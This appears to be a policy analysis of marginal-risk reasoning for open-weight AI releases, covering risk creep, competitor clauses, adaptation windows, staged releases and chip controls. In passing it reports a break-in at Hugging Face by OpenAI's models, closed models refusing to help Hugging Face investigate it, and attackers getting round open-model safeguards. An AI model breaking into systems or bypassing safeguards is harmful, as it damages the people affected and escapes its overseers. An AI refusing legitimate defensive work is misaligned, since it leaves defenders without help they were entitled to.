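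Even without being able to measure acceleration, a developer could learn something about it before a release by checking whether its model equals or exceeds the best closed ones, and whether the weights or the accompanying paper reveal a method that leading laboratories seem to lack. OpenAI's gpt-oss clearly did not match the best closed models, since it scored below o3 overall. Whether it revealed such a method is harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those it used for o3 and kept most of the details private.

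## What do comparisons with existing models leave out?

An assessor who compares a new model with existing ones judges one release at a time. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but a series of them can make open-weight models more dangerous than anyone would have approved in one step. The result also depends on which existing models the assessor picks. Several large developers now consider their competitors' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards need to be.

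### Ten small steps

Suppose a test measures how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the best open-weight model scores 0. Developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model already available. Separately, experts judge that any open-weight model scoring above 15 would be too dangerous. Various companies then release ten open-weight models, each scoring two points higher than the last.

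| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Passes the three-point rule? | Within the limit of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Seventh | 14 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Eighth | 16 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Tenth | 20 | 2 | Yes | No |

All ten releases pass the comparison because each becomes the baseline for the next. A company that went from 0 to 20 in one release would fail it, although the public would end up with the same model. The absolute limit stops the eighth release. Its developer could fairly reply that it adds no more than the seventh did, but the three-point rule never stops any release in this series for that same reason.

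Measurement error can completely hide small improvements from one model to the next. Some of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had margins of error of several points, so ten developers in a row could each truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model, even if scores rose by 20 points in total.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI raised this problem in the study that supported the release of gpt-oss. They judged the model's marginal risk to be small, but advised developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk too. Otherwise, a series of releases could gradually push such models to the High or Critical level "even without any clear step change improvements". They thought even small open models might reach the High level if AI kept improving at a similar pace.

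### The choice of baseline

The same release can look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. For example, a new open-weight model might score 60 on the same kind of test after attackers have retrained it.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | What the release seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Books and internet search, without generative AI | 10 | 50 |
| The best closed model, with working safeguards | 20 | 40 |
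| The best existing open-weight model | 57 | 3 |
| The same closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 65 | Nothing |

Each figure is right for some attackers. An attacker who can reliably trick the closed model gains nothing from the release. One who cannot, but who can already run the best open-weight model, gains three points. The figure of 40 would apply to many more people if no comparable open-weight model existed, as is the case for the first developer to publish one.

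Wallace and colleagues used the closed model o3 without its refusals as a baseline for biology. For hacking, they used the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, so bypassing its refusals would have made little difference. By then, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, another closed product, as High in biology. If the company had used ChatGPT Agent without its safeguards as the only baseline, even an open-weight model at the High level could have appeared to add nothing.

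Baselines also differ in whether they change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers don't consistently specify which they use. A post-AI baseline rises with every release, which creates the ten-step problem, but the tenth release would add 20 points when measured against a fixed baseline.

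Two leading developers use fixed baselines to define danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its misuse levels by the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. For help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. But both companies also consider competitors' models when they decide what to do about a dangerous model, so those decisions still depend on a moving baseline.

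### Safety policies that refer to competitors

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of these policies explicitly or implicitly compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. They wrote the analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London.

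| Company | Version analysed | How other models affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger level, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may protect weights less strictly if similar public models have weaker security. |
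| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that it would add little risk if another developer had already passed the same level without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a developer would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it achieves little. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards take time and money, although none of the policies gives competition as a reason for relaxing them.

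OpenAI attaches four conditions to its clause. It says it would rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it.

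To use such a clause properly, a company must first know that its rival's model has reached the dangerous level, which is difficult to determine even for its own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a company might have to rely on published scores from different tests, which may exaggerate what the model can do.

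The company must also know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge each other's safeguards when they seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own.

Even with this information, relaxing safeguards could increase the total risk. Misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's dangerous model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. Some would just try the most famous model. The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a second service that gives dangerous medical advice will harm additional people.

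Open-weight models make this assessment much easier, because a competitor can download the weights, run its own tests and see how easily the safeguards can be removed. An open-weight release is therefore probably the event most likely to give closed developers a well-supported reason to relax their precautions. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing a developer to consider comparisons with open models when deciding how well to protect its weights. That seems sensible, since protecting weights from theft achieves little if thieves can download equally capable ones.

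The same argument works less well for the safeguards on a public service. Someone who can use a popular chatbot may be unable to set up a very large open-weight model, and Williams and colleagues note that switching from a closed model to an open one can be relatively costly. If the chatbot's developer relaxes its safeguards because of the open release, that person gains a capability that the open weights had not given them in practice. An assessment of the open release will probably miss this harm, because it compares the new model with closed models as they are safeguarded at the time.

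Meta's wording creates a different problem. If two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither model counts as critical, because a catastrophe could occur with only the other. Williams and colleagues describe a legal puzzle with the same structure, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

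### How the policies have changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version set strong future safeguards and implied that the company would pause development or release if it could not keep risks acceptable, but a footnote let it weaken those safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops the pause commitment and sets weaker future safeguards by default, which the company will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

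Anthropic argues that one company cannot control the total risk, because if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The version in force since July 2026 still allows arguments from marginal risk but makes them more visible. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and has promised to acknowledge significant risks even when its contribution is small. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its share is low, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the company's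 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

These reports could reveal the cumulative problem but not necessarily stop it, since Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Even so, they came to see the rewrite more positively, particularly because the new reports and a public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pause commitment worries them less than some others, partly because the old promise was always conditional. Keeping it and then using the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry, among other things, that other companies may weaken their commitments without adding similar reports, and that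 Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

Google DeepMind's policy has changed less. In September 2025, the company removed a line that had made its adoption of safeguards depend on what others did. But under the April 2026 version, the company still treats the added risk of misuse as probably low when similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

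OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in September 2026, when it classified Astra as its first model with Critical hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It has promised to revise the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach after early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

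### Does any policy limit acceleration?

The current frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all set thresholds for models that can do or speed up AI research, but none limits how much a release may speed up AI progress elsewhere.

Anthropic's threshold comes closest to measuring speed. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities advance at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. If developers normally gained a factor of 3 each year from more compute and another 3 from better algorithms, normal progress would be ninefold a year, and twice that rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

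However, the doubling counts only if automated research is a plausible cause of much of it. Anthropic would not cross the threshold if it doubled its rate of progress by adopting methods from somebody else's open-weight model. The policy covers advancing the frontier in one other place, where Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, but there it calls for an account of the benefits.

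Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that developers have used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It recommends stronger security for such a model because anyone with unrestricted access to its weights could use it to develop more powerful ones. But the threshold depends on how much the model has already sped up AI development, so a weaker model that revealed a valuable training method would not reach it.

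OpenAI has started to publish measurements of its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Such tracking would give outsiders more information about acceleration inside the companies, but little about how much one company's release helps another.

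The same publication shows that restricting a dangerous model is different from slowing research. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra in August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week across the analysed reinforcement-learning work. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Laws may also lack a limit on acceleration, though this is less certain. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so these laws seem more likely to omit such a limit than to include one. This is an inference from the laws' origins, and their detailed rules could differ from the frameworks.

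### Why keep the comparison?

An absolute limit used alone would block many harmless releases. Suppose that in the ten-step example one company ignores the limit and publishes a model that scores 16. Another company then builds a model that also scores 16 but runs on cheaper hardware and works in languages the first one handles badly. Attackers who can use the first model gain little from the second, while schools and clinics may gain a lot, but the absolute limit still forbids its release. Assessors need to compare the second model with the first to see that the danger already exists.

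Comparing a model with existing ones is also more practical than estimating its absolute risk. Williams and colleagues, who criticise competitor clauses, accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but evaluators can give two models the same test. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But regulators there expect safety to stay level or improve, so an airline could hardly persuade them to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had a worse safety record.

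Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk altogether. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and objects to excusing such risks because others are taking them too. But a proper calculation of marginal risk would not excuse the laboratory. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is about 9.6% a month. Closing one reduces this to about 8.6%, so each laboratory adds nearly one percentage point.

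Developers can excuse a new model by pointing to an existing one only when one source of danger can replace the other. A second model with the same instructions for making a weapon may add little risk, because an attacker needs only one. But a second company that might lose control of its own system adds almost as much risk as the first. Developers should therefore not cite a rival model's equal score to dismiss the risk of losing control along with the risk of misuse.

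### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to require that a release both add little to existing models and stay below an absolute limit, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. Because tests are imprecise, the limit needs a warning level below it. Google DeepMind uses such "alert thresholds" for its own models. In the example, an alert at 12 would prompt a closer look at the sixth release, two releases before the series crossed 15. The hardest question is what to do after somebody has crossed the limit. An exception for models that add nothing further would allow useful releases, but it would also reward the second company to ignore the limit.

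Periodic reviews could measure the total change across many small steps by comparing today's best open-weight model with one from a fixed date, whoever made the models in between. In the example, a reviewer who checked after every fifth release would see scores of 10 and then 20, and would miss the crossing at 16. It would be safer to start a review whenever the total change since the last one reached a set size. Google DeepMind similarly compares each new version of a model with the last version that had a full assessment, so small changes can add up until they require a new assessment. Nobody appears to be responsible for doing this across all developers. Anthropic's regular reports come closest, but they concentrate on its own models. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise in total risk is more likely to go unnoticed without a regulator or another body to monitor it.

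Shared baselines would make such reviews possible. If every developer compared its results with the same models from 2023, as well as with the best current open-weight model and a closed model with its safeguards on, readers could see both the latest change and the total change since 2023. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that comparisons could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices. A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The 2023 models will eventually be of little use for judging what an attacker can do without the new release, and developers may learn to do well on any test that stays the same for years.

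A cumulative review would also measure acceleration better than an assessment of a single release, whose effect is probably too small to detect. Leading laboratories could report each year which published methods they had adopted and how much training compute those methods had saved. They would have to disclose some training details they now keep secret, perhaps in confidence to a regulator, and they would still have to guess how soon they would have found the methods themselves.

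## Which policies act on which effect?

Companies' safety policies mostly govern what happens to a model after training, so they act on diffusion. Governments and developers can also limit training or slow the companies that follow the leaders. It matters which effect a policy acts on, because delaying a dangerous capability can leave people less time to prepare for its spread.

| Policy | When the capability first exists | When others get it |
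|---|---|---|
| Limits on the leaders' training or compute | Later | Later if followers depend on the leaders, otherwise unchanged |
| Staged release or restricted access | Unchanged | Later for anyone outside the approved group |
| Tiered openness, with stricter rules for more dangerous models | Unchanged | Later, or never for the most dangerous models |
| Chip controls on followers | Unchanged unless a follower would have been first | Later |
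| Limits on distillation | Unchanged unless a follower would have been first | Later |

### Limits before and during training

Only limits on the leaders' training directly affect when a capability first exists. Suppose a government had capped spending on any training run at $100 million in the earlier example with three developers. The $1 billion developer would then need training to become ten times as efficient before it could reach capability c, which would take about 20 months at Amodei's rough rate of a fourfold gain per year. The $100 million developer would reach c on the same day, so the cap would both delay the capability and remove the period in which only one company has it.

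A cap on training compute has to count later training as well as the building of new base models, or it will miss gains like those in GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

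Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, models trained without it resist malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. The developer can then publish the weights without spreading that capability. However, an attacker can supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, which relies on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

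### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between when a dangerous capability first exists and when it becomes widely available. During this window, few people can misuse the capability, and defenders can repair software and change their procedures. Suppose a capability reaches open-weight models four months after it first exists, which is close to some recent estimates of the lag. If defences take six months to prepare, the window is two months too short. A three-month delay can help, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on who is delayed.

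| Policy | Capability first exists | Open weights | Window | Defences ready | Time without defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Open release waits 3 months | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months | Month 6 | None |
| Leader waits 3 months, followers depend on it | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months | Month 9 | 2 months |
| Leader waits 3 months, followers do not depend on it | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month | Month 9 | 5 months |

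Followers depend on the leader if they need to copy its methods or train on its answers. In practice they probably depend on it partly. If the leader waits x months and this delays the followers by a share d of that time, the window is

4 − x(1 − d) months.

With a three-month delay and d at one half, the window is 2.5 months. It never exceeds four months, however long the leader waits. If the leader waits more than four months and the followers can reach the capability without the leader, one of them gets there first and may publish the weights immediately, leaving no window.

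These figures assume that defenders can't start work until the capability exists. This is realistic when they need the new model to find the flaws it could exploit. But a hospital can back up its records, and a software company can learn to distribute fixes faster, before any AI can attack them. If defenders could start all six months of work at month 0, regardless of what the leader did, they would finish at month 6. Delaying a leader that the followers depend on would then work as well as delaying the open release.

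The window also matters mainly for misuse. In the earlier example of loss of control, researchers had a 50% chance of being too late for a dangerous system due in January 2032. Delaying that system by three months would reduce the chance to about 44%, if the researchers kept working at the same pace. Delaying only the open release would leave the chance at 50%, because the danger starts with the first such system.

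### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company yet had strong enough safeguards for a general release, and that many companies would soon have similar models. The partners maintain software that much of the internet depends on, so their fixes protect many people who never had access to the model.

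After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. At that rate, the true total would be nearly 3,900. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14% of those reported and about 2% of the expected total.

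The count came early, and Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow. But Anthropic also said fixes were slowed because people have to check each report and write each repair. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked for reports to be sent more slowly. Companies working on their own code were faster. In three weeks, they used the weaker, publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws.

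Users then have to install the repairs. Until they do, a published repair can help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A restricted model speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up the later steps. Paying for more maintainers could therefore be as useful as delaying a release. In the timeline, shortening the work from six months to four would close the gap without a delay.

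The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic's own figures for open-source software largely support the first complaint. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is reasonable, but it makes the programme hard for outsiders to judge. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, which is strong evidence of hacking ability but not a direct comparison of how well models find flaws.

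The head start was probably short for finding flaws and longer for exploiting them. By August, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had also been scanning open-source projects with Mythos Preview for some time before most partners could use it, so the capability existed for longer than those partners had to prepare for its spread.

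Restricted access leaves out defenders whom the developer doesn't select. Safeguards on public models can also block defenders. Axios reports that leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it promised to publish the weights about two weeks later, after testing and strengthening the safeguards. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, but only approved security partners could use its most sensitive hacking features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

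By then Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest secret, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026) written before the weights came out. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These figures don't include how many flaws maintainers fixed during the two weeks.

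Two weeks is about the average time Anthropic reported for fixing a single serious flaw. In the timeline, a two-week delay would lengthen the window from four months to four and a half, still a month and a half too short. It would give the developer time for its own tests but everyone else little time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic take a more lasting approach by requiring organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking abilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

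The same article suggests alarm about open-weight hacking models may be excessive, because Kimi K3 did badly in the joint British and American tests. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view three days after the announcement, warning that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would greatly worsen the threat.

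Attackers also need time to learn how to use a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. But Jason Baker, a security consultant Axios interviewed, thought much of the malware people were making with AI was still poor. Defenders may therefore have somewhat more time than the release date suggests, but they can't rely on this because one skilled group can build a tool that many others use.

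A staged release achieves little if somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. When Z.ai delayed its model, Kimi K3 was already available and about as good overall, but it was much worse at writing attacks, so the delay did postpone access to a stronger attack-writing capability.

### Chip and distillation controls

Chip controls can slow an open-weight developer even if it doesn't want to wait. In the timeline, slowing the followers by three months gives the same seven-month window as persuading them to postpone their release.

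On November 19, 2026, a new American rule extended these controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions.

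Moonshot expects that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and the rule requires licences rather than banning all access.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each of its models were three months behind at release, roughly as Kimi K3 was, the lag would average six months with a release every six months and nine months with a release every year. The increase would be smaller if other developers released models in between. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also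 gives nine months as the most that Chinese models may fall behind.

Limits on distillation may already be having an effect. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by November 26. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, Z.ai depends on the leaders to some extent. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports similar allegations that Moonshot used American models and restricted Nvidia chips to develop K3. Neither case shows how large the dependence is, and Lambert doubted that distillation contributed much to K3.

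Shortages can also encourage followers to make better use of what they have. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If leading laboratories adopt such designs, controls meant to slow diffusion could speed up progress at the frontier.

The chips themselves may also go to the leaders. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. The rule may not have caused that fall, but if it makes computing power cheaper for American laboratories, new capabilities could arrive slightly sooner and spread more slowly.

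In January 2026 the American government loosened its rules on direct chip exports to China, as described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, whereas before they had normally refused them. A window that depends on chip controls can therefore shrink when trade policy changes.

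### The American debate over open-weight models

In July 2026, four months before the new chip rule, the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models directly. It had discussed similar ideas the year before, including a trade blacklist and an order making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Officials who feared these measures would harm innovation blocked them all, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The launch of Kimi K3 revived the debate, and the options now included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers.

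According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. OpenAI's public position was less clear. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists "having more models is a good thing" but did not explicitly oppose a ban.

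Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when many companies can run them. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the outcome, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

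After Silicon Valley protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that Washington had debated a ban "and declined it".

A ban would have done little to protect the adaptation window. People who had downloaded K3 would have kept their copies, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. The ban would have cut off American companies that obey the law, but not criminals or users abroad. A ban on cloud business might have slowed later Chinese models by reducing their makers' income, but it would not have stopped anyone from publishing them.

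Opponents also worried about American leadership in open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open ones. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published makes a similar case for competition and wider access. If the opponents are right, American restrictions could leave the most important decisions about open release to developers Washington has little influence over.

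Following an executive order in June, the government also created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Open-weight models were exempt at first, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering including them. A review at this stage can still prevent a release, but developers' participation depends on whether they want the American government's goodwill. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) doubted that China cared about that. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

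### Three positions on open release

Most people in the debate over open weights support one of three policies: keeping open models behind the frontier, allowing them at the frontier, or requiring evidence of safety first. All three mainly affect diffusion and don't limit how fast the leading laboratories train new models.

Keeping open models at least seven months behind the best closed one would guarantee the defenders in the timeline enough time. Several companies have moved in this direction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay critical of this approach, notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the company's closed models, and that Meta cited new safety concerns when it considered withholding its best models.

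Under this policy, outside researchers could examine only older models' weights, so they might miss problems that appear first in the newest ones. Companies that needed the best model would have to rent it from a few suppliers, who would face less competition. Those suppliers, and any government with influence over them, would also have the most powerful capabilities to themselves for months. The essay warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone else depends on them. A fixed seven-month delay may also be too long for a harmless capability and too short for a dangerous one.

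The AI Frontiers essay proposes allowing open models at the frontier unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This policy deliberately speeds up diffusion and relies on defences elsewhere, such as banks that block suspicious payments and biology companies that control dangerous materials. The essay accepts that governments could require independent tests before release and a written justification for the decision.

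This policy does the least harm to research access and competition. Researchers could study the best models directly, and a small company could adapt one without asking a supplier. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Power would also be less concentrated, though the essay acknowledges that only a few rich companies may be able to afford to train such models.

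The drawback of this policy is that it leaves very little time to prepare defences. If testing took one month and the developer then published the weights, defences in the timeline would be five months late. Leading laboratories could also learn more from a model as good as their own, so this policy is the most likely of the three to make new capabilities arrive sooner. When the essay appeared, its author thought even the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. The hacking results of 2026 have made that view much harder to defend, but they have also made exclusive control of the best models more worrying.

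A third group would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, which suits a decision as irreversible as publishing a model. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes publishing most models while giving only approved researchers access to those that exceed a danger limit. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly lets developers publish models in its green zone, allows staged or restricted release in the yellow zone, and requires developers to suspend release in the red zone. Under either proposal, the window ends when the evidence is good enough, which could be month 6 in the timeline or much later.

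Approved access would preserve much safety research, but it would favour people at recognised institutions. *Beyond the Binary* compares it to the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data. The paper also suggests letting a wider group experiment with models in controlled environments that hide the weights, but some research on how models work internally requires access to them. Testing and access programmes cost money, which large companies can find more easily than small competitors. The people who set the limits and decide whom to trust would also gain considerable power.

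The framework's safety test may be hard for any very capable model to pass. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but the framework reports that researchers reversed the effects of the best such methods by retraining the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. If no safeguard survives this kind of attack, a developer can demonstrate safety only by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that society can already cope with it. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may never be safe to release openly, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
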